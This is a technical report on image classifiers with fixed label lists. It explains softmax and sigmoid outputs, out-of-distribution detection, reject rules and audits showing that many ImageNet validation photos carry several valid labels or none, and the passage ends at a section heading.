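# Image classifiers with a fixed label list, shown scenes with several unlisted or several valid objects

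## Fixed label lists and the images that do not fit them

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one or more labels from a list its builders fixed before training. The list may have only three labels, such as dog, cat and car, or 1,000, as in ImageNet-1K, the photograph collection used in much of the research in this area. The classifier cannot return a label outside the list, whatever the photograph shows. This works well when each photograph shows one object and that object is on the list. But many photographs show two listed objects, a listed object next to an unlisted one, or no listed object.

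### From pixels to labels

Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks with two parts that matter here. The first, by far the larger, turns the pixels into features, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent the visual patterns that helped tell the labels apart during training. The second is a single layer that turns the features into one raw score per label, called a logit. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021) gives the whole computation as $f(x) = W^\top \phi(x)$, where $x$ is the image, $\phi(x)$ its features and $W$ a table of weights with one column per label. Each logit is therefore a weighted sum of the features and can be any real number.

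Two functions turn logits into probabilities. The softmax handles all of them together. If the logits for $K$ labels are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of label $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

and the $K$ probabilities always sum to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a dog produces the logits 4 for dog, −1 for cat and −3 for car. The softmax turns these into 0.992, 0.007 and 0.001. A multiclass classifier returns exactly one label, the one with the highest probability, so here it returns "dog".

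The sigmoid treats each logit without regard to the others:

$$\sigma(z_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_j}}$$

The same three logits become 0.98, 0.27 and 0.05, which need not sum to 1. A multi-label classifier compares each value separately with a threshold, usually 0.5, so it can return one label, all three, or none. It also needs a different kind of target in training. *YolOOD* (Zolfi, Amit and colleagues, 2022) describes this target as a row of zeros and ones, with one entry per label, so an image of a dog with a cat becomes 1, 1, 0.

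Either kind of classifier can have an abstain option, meaning any way to withhold a label. This may be a threshold below which the classifier gives no label, or an extra output such as a background class, which stands for "none of the listed categories".

### Five kinds of photograph

If a classifier's labels are dog, cat and car, a dog is a listed object and a lamp is an unlisted one. Photographs then fall into five kinds.

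| Photograph | Correct answer if the classifier must give one label | Correct answer if it may give any number |
|---|---|---|
| One listed object: a dog | dog | dog |
| Several listed objects: a dog and a cat | dog or cat, though neither is complete | dog and cat |
| Mixed: a dog and a lamp | dog | dog |
| One unlisted object: an octopus | none exists; it would have to abstain | no label |
| Several unlisted objects: a lamp, a tomato and an octopus | none exists; it would have to abstain | no label |

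An image of a dog and a cat mostly causes a scoring problem. Both labels are correct, but if the answer key lists only "dog", the answer "cat" is scored as an error. An image of an octopus is a worse problem, because a multiclass classifier without an abstain option has no correct answer to give. A multi-label classifier can answer correctly by rejecting every label on its list. But that answer is the same for an octopus alone as for a lamp, a tomato and an octopus together, because the classifier has no output for which unlisted objects are in the scene or how many there are.

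### Which label fits, and whether any label fits

Which label fits best is a separate question from whether any label fits. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test suite, defines an ideal classifier as one that recognises whether the true category is on the list and, if so, picks the right label. Softmax probabilities compare the labels only with one another. If the dog photograph produces the logits 4, −1 and −3, and the octopus photograph produces −1, −6 and −8, each octopus logit is five lower than the dog's. The differences between the logits are the same, so softmax gives 0.992, 0.007 and 0.001 in both cases, and the user sees "dog, 99%" under both photographs.

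When no listed label fits an image, the classifier still has to choose one. This matters for safety because the answer may not look doubtful, so a person may see no reason to double-check it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the mild example of a food classifier that labels a user's selfie as a dish. Its more serious example is a self-driving system that encounters an object it was not trained on and should warn the driver and hand over control.

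Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that when a classifier gives an octopus ordinary-looking probabilities, there is no reason to count on its features looking unusual either. Training on cats and dogs rewards a network for features that separate cats from dogs, and an airplane may happen to have the features the network associates with dogs while looking nothing like one. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, address a similar problem in object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. They take features from before the layers that serve only the listed categories, because those later layers are not trained to keep the information that sets an unknown object apart.

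### What "out-of-distribution" means

Researchers usually treat the question of whether any label fits an image as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The opposite of OOD is in-distribution (ID). In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) call the task "notoriously ill-defined", and the literature supports this description.

The main disagreement is over what has to change before an image counts as OOD. Researchers call a change of category semantic shift and a change only in the image's appearance covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the first with a driving system that encounters its first bicycle and the second with one that drives at night among familiar objects. Most work treats only new categories as OOD. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count a blurry image of a dog as ID. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution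 Detection* (2025), by contrast, treats each type of image corruption as a separate OOD family. The wider definition is reasonable in some medical uses, because a cautious hospital may want no answer at all on images from an unfamiliar scanner. Other researchers ignore the source of the image and call it ID if the model classifies it correctly and OOD otherwise, so a dog that the classifier labels as a cat is OOD.

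Studies also disagree about how to treat mixed images, which show both listed and unlisted objects. Some judge each object separately, as *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) does, so one photograph can contain an ID dog and an OOD lamp. Among those that judge the whole image, Zolfi and colleagues call it OOD only if none of its objects is listed. *Building One-class Detector for Anything* (2023) instead aims to flag mixed images for further processing, because the listed object can mask the unlisted one in an OOD score. In *GL-MCM*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue that the choice depends on the task and the user. They point out that most ImageNet photographs of a stretcher also show people, so a rule that admits only single-object images would exclude most stretcher photographs.

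The rest of this report uses Zolfi's definitions of ID and OOD. An image is ID if it contains at least one listed object and OOD if it contains none. The dog, the dog with the cat and the dog with the lamp are all ID, even if the image is blurry or the classifier gets it wrong. The octopus is OOD, and so is the scene with the lamp, the tomato and the octopus.

### Measuring rejection

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each image and rejects those below a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) established MSP as the baseline for later methods, but describes the raw probability as "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation".

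The experiments repeatedly use two measures, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the false positive rate, or the share of OOD images accepted, when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. For example, if that threshold accepts 19 of 20 ID images and 4 of 10 OOD images, the FPR95 is 40%. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one ID and one OOD image in which the ID image has the higher score. The same 20 ID and 10 OOD images make 200 pairs, so if the ID image scores higher in 170 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Neither measure reflects how common OOD images are in actual use. Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD as the positive class, so a false positive in their tables is an ID image that the detector wrongly rejected.

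Li and colleagues used these measures to test detectors that treat doubt about the label as a sign that no label fits. They used human annotations to pick out ImageNet photographs with more than one valid label, and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of 31,807 photographs that its makers had checked to rule out listed objects. For scores computed from the logits, the AUROC was around 0.6, which means that in roughly four pairs out of ten, the photograph with no listed object was scored as more acceptable than the one with several. These scores are often similar whether several labels fit or none does. Across 14 models and all their tests, the average FPR95 of logit-based scores was above 60%.

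Scores that measure distance between features can also fail. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of the cats. The distance score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. They conclude that the whole approach has no easy fix, but their results with larger models are slightly more encouraging. They trained a test detector on the largest model's features for both ID and OOD images. Although that model had learned from internet-scale data, the detector still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC. That shortfall is a real limit, but the result also suggests that the features contained most of the information and that the usual scores failed to extract it.

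### From closed lists to open set recognition

For a long time, researchers did not question the closed label list because their tests used the same list. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (July 2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues observed that almost all computer vision evaluations drew their test images from the same categories as the training images. Earlier work on faces had already considered images from unlisted categories, as Geng, Huang and Chen describe in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018). Older classifiers with a reject option could also decline to answer, but Geng and colleagues note that these still assumed a closed list and declined when they could not choose between two listed categories. Scheirer and colleagues wanted "unknown" to always be a valid answer, and they were the first to state the problem formally.

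They also proposed a measure of how open a task is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training categories}}{\text{testing categories} + \text{target categories}}}$$

If a classifier is trained to recognize dogs, cats and cars, and is tested on those plus lamps, tomatoes and octopuses, openness is $1 - \sqrt{6/9}$, or about 18%. If the test contains only dogs, cats and cars, openness is zero.

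Scheirer and colleagues modified the support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time. In its linear form, it divides the feature space in two with a flat boundary. It labels everything on the dog side a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so a raccoon that falls on that side is labeled a dog. They used the term open space risk for the share of a label's region that lies far from any known example. To reduce it, they added a second boundary parallel to the first, so that the label covers only the space between the two.

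In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) extended the idea to neural networks with a method called OpenMax. They wrote that thresholding the softmax amounts to "rejecting uncertain predictions, rather than rejecting unknown classes". For each label, OpenMax averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly, which gives a typical pattern. An image of a hammerhead shark, for example, also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales. OpenMax then fits a statistical curve to the largest distances between the correctly classified images and their label's pattern. For a new image, it lowers the logits of the top-ranked labels according to how far the image lies from their patterns, and adds the amount removed to a new "unknown" output. It then applies a softmax to the extended list and rejects the image if "unknown" ranks first or if the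 top probability is too low.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 from categories no longer on the list, and 15,000 artificial images that other researchers had designed to fool networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the plain network. It still did poorly on images from unlisted categories that closely resemble listed ones.

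OpenMax also tended to reject photographs with several objects. One of Bendale and Boult's examples shows an agama, a kind of lizard, together with a jeep, and both are on the ImageNet list. OpenMax rejected the agama label for the whole picture, but accepted "jeep" and "agama" when given a crop of each. Bendale and Boult counted such rejections as useful, since the plain network often got these images wrong. By the definition of ID used here, though, a detector that rejects the picture has made a mistake.

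Later work somewhat weakened the case for special methods. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reported that classifiers that are better at sorting listed categories are also better at rejecting unlisted ones, so ordinary improvements in training also improve rejection with the plain MSP score. The two goals can still conflict. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, examined methods that keep adjusting a network to the images it receives in use, and found that these methods have difficulty balancing accuracy on known categories with rejection of unknown ones.

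The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues groups open set recognition with four related problems: anomaly detection, novelty detection, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and outlier detection. Open set recognition and OOD detection both require the classifier to classify images from the listed categories and reject the rest. In image classification, they differ mainly in how researchers build the tests. Open set studies usually split one dataset into known and unknown categories, whereas OOD studies take the unknown images from a second dataset.

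In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) consider open set recognition to have merged into out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in research that uses vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. These models may have been trained on images of almost anything, so OOD can no longer be defined by distance from the training data. The paper instead counts an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the categories the user has typed in. If the user's list is dog, cat and car, a picture of an octopus is OOD even if the model was trained on thousands of octopus pictures.

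## Theory: what each kind of output can and cannot say

### Four designs and the answers they allow

The form of a classifier's output limits which answers it can give, however well it is trained. A multiclass classifier with $K$ labels has $K$ possible answers. Adding a "none" answer makes $K+1$, and *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition* (2018) defines its task this way. A multi-label classifier can return any subset of the list, which gives $2^K$ answers. Wydmuch, Kuznetsov and colleagues explicitly count the empty subset among these in *A no-regret generalization of hierarchical softmax to extreme multi-label classification* (2018). Adding a separate flag for "something unlisted" doubles the number to $2^{K+1}$. For the labels dog, cat and car, the four designs allow 3, 4, 8 and 16 answers.

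| Photograph | One label ($K$) | One label or "none" ($K+1$) | Any subset ($2^K$) | Any subset plus a flag ($2^{K+1}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One listed object: a dog | Correct: dog | Correct: dog | Correct: dog | Correct: dog, flag off |
| Several listed objects: a dog and a cat | Incomplete: dog or cat | Incomplete: dog or cat | Correct: dog and cat | Correct: dog and cat, flag off |
| Mixed: a dog and a lamp | Correct, but omits the lamp: dog | Correct, but omits the lamp: dog | Correct, but omits the lamp: dog | Correct: dog, flag on |
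| One unlisted object: an octopus | No correct answer | Correct: "none" | Correct: no label | Correct: no label, flag on |
| Several unlisted objects: a lamp, a tomato and an octopus | No correct answer | Correct: "none" | Correct: no label | Correct: no label, flag on |

Only the design with the flag can output "a dog and something unknown". It can also distinguish an octopus from a bare wall, because the flag stays off for the wall. It can't count or name unlisted objects.

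A classifier may rarely give the right answer even when its output format allows it. *Multi-Label Open Set Recognition* (Wang, Hang and Zhang, 2024) was the first paper to state the flagged design as a formal problem. Its example is a photograph in which car, ship, building, tree, cloud and sky are on the list and sea, mountain and trestle bridge are not. Unlisted objects nearly always appear next to listed ones, so a detector can't just look for images that resemble nothing in the training data. Almost any outdoor photograph contains something unlisted, and a flag that is always on is useless, so someone has to decide which unlisted things should trigger it.

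*Classifier-induced Reciprocal Points for Multi-label Open-set Recognition* (Wang, Rui and Zhang, 2026) sets the flag when the classifier's confidence in its surest labels falls below a threshold. This assumes that an unlisted label lowers the classifier's confidence in the listed ones, but an unlisted lamp may not lower its confidence in a clearly visible dog beside it. On seven collections of text documents, the method reached AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.63, so a design can have an output for every case and still be far from working. Results on photographs might be better or worse.

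### What the softmax discards

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. For any constant $c$,

$$\frac{e^{z_j+c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_j}}{e^c \sum_k e^{z_k}} = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The factor $e^c$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. This makes it safe to subtract the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials, as *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) recommends, to keep the numbers from growing too large for the computer. Multiplying the logits does change the result, as *The Z-loss* (2016) points out. Doubling (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) raises the top probability from 0.79 to 0.96.

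This example compares a photograph that clearly shows a dog and a cat with a photograph of two unlisted objects that faintly resemble a dog and a cat. The logits are invented and given in the order dog, cat, car.

| Photograph | Logits | Softmax | Sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog and a cat | 4, 4, −2 | 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.12 |
| Two faint resemblances | −2, −2, −8 | 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.0003 |

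Each logit in the second row is six lower than the one above it, so the two rows have identical softmax probabilities, and no threshold on those probabilities can distinguish the two photographs. With sigmoids and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly returns "dog and cat" for the first photograph and no label for the second.

The reason lies in what a softmax probability means. Liao, Gavves and colleagues, in *Quasibinary Classifier for Images with Zero and Multiple Labels*, write it as the probability of a label given that exactly one label applies. A short calculation connects this with the sigmoids. Suppose that each sigmoid gives the true probability that its object is present, and that the objects appear independently. The probability that label $j$ is the only one present is then

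$$\sigma(z_j)\prod_{k \neq j}\bigl(1-\sigma(z_k)\bigr) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\prod_k (1+e^{z_k})}$$

Dividing this by its sum over all labels cancels the product and leaves the softmax. For the dog and the cat, the sigmoids give an 85% probability that both are present without a car, and only a 3% probability that exactly one listed object is present. For the faint resemblances, they give a 78% probability that no listed object is present and a 21% probability that exactly one is. The softmax shows only how that 3% or 21% is divided among the labels, which is the same in both cases.

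Liao and colleagues object that sigmoids make a separate yes-or-no decision for each label without accounting for how labels go together, which lowers accuracy and makes the scores hard to compare between labels. Their quasibinary classifier instead divides the exponential of each label's score by one constant shared across all labels and images.

Softmax training also does little to control the overall level of the logits. *The Z-loss* gives the gradient of the usual training loss as $p_j$ for each wrong label and $p_j - 1$ for the right one. These terms sum to zero, so training pushes the right logit up exactly as hard as it pushes all the others down combined, and it does not directly control the average logit. The average can still drift because the labels share underlying features.

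In practice, the level of the logits is often informative anyway. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of them. Their top softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99. The paper's energy score, $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, retains the level of the logits. The scores were −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and −7.11 for the house number, and a lower score means an image is more like the training data. For the two photographs in the table, the energies are −4.69 and 1.31. JointEnergy extends the score to multi-label classifiers by summing evidence from every label.

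Keeping the overall level of the logits doesn't always help. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) agree that the softmax loses information by dropping the level, but they found that ID and OOD images often have similar average logits in CLIP, a vision-language model. The gap between the top logit and the rest distinguished them more reliably, and a softmax score generally separated the two groups better than MaxLogit, which uses the top logit alone. Their own score, LogitGap, averages that gap and did better still. But a constant added to every logit also cancels out of LogitGap, and both photographs in the table score exactly 3. The gap is a good indicator of an ID image when one listed object dominates, but it is unreliable when two compete.

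### How averaging mixes the objects in a scene

Whether two objects produce logits like those in the table depends on how the network combines the parts of an image. In many networks, the features just before the last layer lie on a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, with one list of numbers per location. Global average pooling takes the mean over all locations, and the last layer turns that mean into logits. Let $h_i$ be the features at location $i$, $N$ the number of locations, $W$ the table of weights and $b$ a fixed offset for each label. Then

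$$z = W^\top\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N h_i\Bigr) + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \bigl(W^\top h_i + b\bigr)$$

The second step holds because multiplying a sum by $W^\top$ is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, and because the mean of $N$ copies of $b$ is $b$. The expression in the last brackets is the final layer's output for location $i$ alone. An image's logits are therefore the mean of the logits at its locations. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) gives the same algebra. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) had already used the idea to draw class activation maps, which show the parts of an image that the network uses as evidence for a label.

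Suppose that two unlisted objects each fill half the image. One resembles a dog and has local logits (4, −4, −4). The other resembles a cat and has (−4, 4, −4). Either object alone would give an MSP of 0.999, and the classifier would accept it. With both present, the logits average to (0, 0, −4) and the MSP falls to 0.495. A second unlisted object can therefore make rejection easier, but only if it resembles a different label. If both objects resembled dogs, the MSP would stay at 0.999.

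If the two halves instead contain a real dog and a real cat, with stronger local logits of (12, −4, −4) and (−4, 12, −4), the average is (4, 4, −4) and the MSP is 0.500. An MSP threshold of 0.6 rejects both this image and the one with two unlisted objects, and a threshold of 0.4 accepts both. MaxLogit can separate them because the top logit is 4 for this image and 0 for the other. But if the real animals had produced top local logits of only 4, the averages would have been identical, and no score computed from the final logits could distinguish the images.

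Small objects suffer in another way. A dog with a local logit of 4 covers a quarter of the image, and its label has a logit of −4 everywhere else. The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 4 + \tfrac{3}{4}\times(-4) = -2$$

The sigmoid turns this into 0.12, so a multi-label classifier with a threshold of 0.5 misses the dog. To be found, the dog would have to fill more than half the image with the same local logits, or have a local logit above 12 at the same size. Training on many small dogs can teach a network to produce such high logits, so the risk of missing an object is greatest when it is smaller than it usually was in training.

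A multiclass classifier can get the same image right. If cat and car have logits of −4 everywhere, the final logits are (−2, −4, −4), and the softmax gives dog a probability of 0.79. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it can identify a small object even when every logit is low, though the same property keeps it from showing that no listed object is present.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) provides some evidence that averaging hides objects. Karjauv applied the last layer of five trained classifiers to each location separately, using ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. When classifying the whole image, the classifiers were right for 3.8% to 23.3% of images, but the correct label ranked first in at least one location in 30.6% to 56.9% of images. Part of that difference arises because 49 locations give a classifier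 49 chances to be right. A user also wouldn't know which location's label to trust.

Other ways of combining locations handle small objects better. Taking the maximum would give the small dog its full logit of 4. *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (2021) shows that the logarithm of the summed exponentials works as an "or" over locations, giving a high result if the object is present anywhere. However, this result grows with the number of locations. With 49 locations that all have a logit of −4, it is about −0.1, close to the point where a sigmoid classifier would report a dog that isn't there. Averaging the exponentials before taking the logarithm removes this effect and gives the quarter-image dog a logit of 2.6, or a sigmoid value of 0.93. With all these methods, though, one small patch of an unlisted object that looks like a dog can be enough to produce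 the label.

The averaging formula is exact, but the output at each location also depends on other parts of the image. In convolutional networks, which build up features from neighbouring patches, the areas that feed adjacent locations overlap. In transformers, self-attention lets every location draw on all the others. In two networks that use self-attention, Karjauv found that the correct label came first in at least one background location in about 90% of images, but in only 36% to 38% once he had covered up the object. Much of the apparent evidence in the background had come from the object itself, although covering it also makes the image unnatural. In such a network, a small dog can affect the outputs at locations well beyond the quarter of the image it occupies.

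The formula doesn't hold for some networks. Attention pooling gives locations unequal weights that depend on the image. Many transformers instead collect information in an extra element, the class token, and classify from that. The formula also fails when the last stage has several nonlinear layers. When Karjauv replaced the single last layer of a small network with three layers, accuracy on whole images rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object locations with the correct label fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. The worked numbers above describe networks with average pooling and a linear last layer, and are at best a rough guide to other networks.

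### What a softmax learns from one label per image

Training adds a further difficulty, because many collections record one label even when a photograph shows two listed objects. Imagine a large number of photographs that look alike to the network, each with a clear dog and a clear cat. Annotators labelled a fraction $q$ of them "dog" and the rest "cat". If the softmax gives dog the probability $p$ and cat the remainder, the average training loss is

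$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $p = q$. If annotators chose the dog 70% of the time, the ideal softmax gives dog 0.7 and cat 0.3. These numbers are the rates at which annotators chose each label. They don't measure doubt about whether the animals are present, since both certainly are. More training data of the same kind only makes the estimate of 0.7 more precise.

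The choice of label can even change which one comes first. Wydmuch and colleagues prove this with an example in which the label is a random pick from the objects present. Put in terms of animals and cars, an unclear photograph has a 10% chance of showing only a dog, a 50% chance of showing a dog and a cat, and a 40% chance of showing only a car. A dog is present with probability 0.6, a cat with 0.5 and a car with 0.4. But when both animals are present, each gets the label only half the time:

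| Label | Chance that the object is present | Chance that it is the recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 |
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Car | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A perfectly trained softmax classifier can return "car" even when a dog is more likely to be present. The car scores higher because it is always the only labeled object in its scenes, while the dog's score is split with other objects. Wydmuch and colleagues also prove that this reversal can't happen if objects appear independently of one another. It is limited to objects that tend to appear together or apart, which are common in real scenes.

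Recording every label helps, but how much depends on the output. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2019) compared several ways to train on such data in *Multilabel reductions*. With a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, the ideal score is the chance that the object is present. With a softmax trained once on each label in the image, Menon and colleagues find that the ideal score is that chance divided by the expected number of labels. In the example that number is 1.5, so the scores become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and the dog ranks first again. But when two objects are certainly present, each scores only 0.5, and when four are, each scores 0.25. A fixed MSP threshold would then reject scenes because they contain many objects.

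Annotators don't choose which object to label at random, either. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) assumes they do, but calls this an oversimplification and suggests that people may skip small objects. *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning* (2023) models annotators who favour large objects, objects near the centre of the image, or particular categories. If annotators always choose the larger animal, a softmax classifier learns to give a large dog a probability near 1 even when a smaller cat is plainly visible beside it. A high MSP therefore doesn't prove that an image contains only one listed object.

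ImageNet's annotators judged whether a proposed label applied, so $q$ there also reflects how the collectors proposed labels. The choice of label is still ambiguous. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for more than 70% of the images it studied, annotators selected another label at least half as often as the official one.

A network trained with one label per image can still learn to recognise the other objects, even if its measured accuracy is low. Karjauv generated pictures with three to five geometric symbols each, drawn from 20 kinds, and labelled each picture with one of its symbols, chosen at random. A convolutional network and a transformer trained on 500,000 of these pictures reached an accuracy of about 26%. Because the labels were random, even a network that recognised every symbol would average only 26.1%, the mean of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. When Karjauv read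 the predictions location by location, the convolutional network gave a correct symbol in 94% of the locations that contained one. The transformer did so in 63%, which he attributes partly to a light training procedure.

### When it pays to decline

An abstain option needs a rule for when to use it. The classic one is Chow's rule, from 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs $c$. If the most likely label has probability $p_{\max}$, giving it has an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}$. The classifier should therefore decline when

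$$1 - p_{\max} > c$$

With $c = 0.2$, the classifier should answer only if the top probability is at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same cost to show that the rule does not require full knowledge of the probabilities. Once a label's probability is known to be above 0.8, its exact value does not matter, but the estimate must be on the correct side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each label.

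Chow's rule works well for a blurred animal that is either a dog or a cat. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, either answer has an even chance of being wrong, so declining is sensible. A sharp photograph of a dog and a cat can produce the same probabilities, and the classifier declines again, although either label would name an object that is there. This happens because the rule counts any label other than the recorded one as an error. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule more generally, with the classifier declining when the expected loss reaches $c$. If a label counts as wrong only when its object is absent, the expected loss for "dog" is one minus the probability that a dog is present. With a sigmoid output of 0.98, that loss is 0.02, so the classifier should answer if $c$ is higher. A softmax trained on one label per image can't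 provide the probability that a dog is present, because it estimates how often "dog" is the recorded label.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases where the model can't reliably settle the answer, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still uses this division. Chow's rule is a form of ambiguity rejection, because its probabilities assume that every image has a listed label. If an image of an octopus, which isn't on the list, gets 0.992 for dog, the expected loss from answering appears to be 0.008, and the rule accepts the image.

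Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, work out the best rule when both problems can occur. The classifier should decline when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,(1 - p_{\max}) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

$c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for rejecting an ID image, and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for accepting an OOD one. The fraction compares how common such an image is among OOD images with how common it is among ID images. If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, the fraction has no effect and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If the two penalties sum to 1, the decision depends only on the fraction and not on doubt about the label. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the same two quantities, label doubt and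 the fraction, in a different way.

In this example, $c_{\text{in}}$ is 0.1 and $c_{\text{out}}$ is 0.3, which are again invented values. A dog photograph with a top probability of 0.992 and a fraction of 0.01 scores 0.008, well under the limit of 0.1. An octopus photograph with the same top probability but a fraction of 5 scores about 1.5, so the classifier should decline. The softmax output is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other information.

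Narasimhan and colleagues show that no single MSP threshold can fix this. Suppose octopus is the only unlisted category. In one image, dog, cat and car each have a true probability of 33% and octopus has 1%. In another, the three listed labels have 1% each and octopus has 97%. A classifier with only the three listed labels rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, so each label gets a third and the MSP is the same for both images.

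Rescaling probabilities over the listed labels can also rank an image of an unlisted object above one of a listed object. If an image has a true probability of 96% for octopus, which is unlisted, 3% for dog, and 0.5% each for cat and car, rescaling raises dog to 75%, giving an MSP of 0.75. A blurred photograph that certainly shows a dog or a cat, at 60% to 40%, has an MSP of only 0.6. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.75 therefore accepts the image that is probably an octopus and rejects the blurred photograph. Narasimhan and colleagues add that MaxLogit can fail as well, since it also uses no information about what OOD images look like.

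That information is hard to get because nobody can list everything a camera might capture. Narasimhan and colleagues offer two approximations. One combines an existing score for doubt about the label with an existing OOD score, and needs only ID images. The other also learns from a mix of ID and OOD images collected in actual use. The resulting rule depends on where those images were collected, so it should flag a possible octopus much more readily in an aquarium than in a kennel.

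## Audits: how many benchmark photographs break the one-label rule

ImageNet has one label per photograph because of how its makers collected the photographs. They searched the web for each category's name, then asked crowd workers whether that object was in the picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* notes that the workers had explicit instructions to ignore clutter. A photograph from a search for "desk" therefore kept the label "desk" even if it also showed other objects that can be on the list, such as a monitor and a coffee mug. Several groups have since re-examined the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing, to see what else they contain.

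### The 2026 re-annotation

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) provides new labels for all 50,000 images. The seven annotators were not specialists, but they trained for the work and labelled one group of related categories at a time, so that nobody had to remember all 1,000 labels. Before labelling a group, they looked through its photographs and wrote down what each label meant in practice, because the official names can mislead. The category "ear, spike", for example, nominally covers spikes of grain, but nearly all its photographs show corn.

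For each image, the annotators could use or ignore five suggested boxes from an object detector and 20 suggested labels from a vision-language model. They drew a box around each listed object they noticed on first viewing. A second pass, with suggestions from multimodal language models, is still under way, and Volkov and colleagues expect it to change little.

In the audit, 16,666 images (33.3%) had several valid labels, 1,886 (3.8%) had no listed object, and the other 31,448 had exactly one valid label. About half of the multi-label images have two labels, but 970 have six or more. One photograph whose official label is "computer mouse" now has eight labels, including desk, T-shirt and window shade.

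An image with several valid labels may show only one object. For example, a woollen cardigan gets both "cardigan" and "wool" on the same box. In 912 of the multi-label images, no second box has a label of its own, which leaves about 31.5% of all images with at least two separately labelled things. That figure includes images where one thing is part of the other, such as a keyboard and its space bar.

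Volkov and colleagues also report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Their counts add up to this figure only if the images with no listed object are included. The new labels omit the original one in 2,763 single-label images and 1,387 multi-label images, and adding the 1,886 images with no listed object gives 6,036, or 12.1%. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labeled "pier", but others are harder to detect. The annotators corrected a "Saharan horned viper" to a sidewinder only after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

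### Why the rate depends on the instructions

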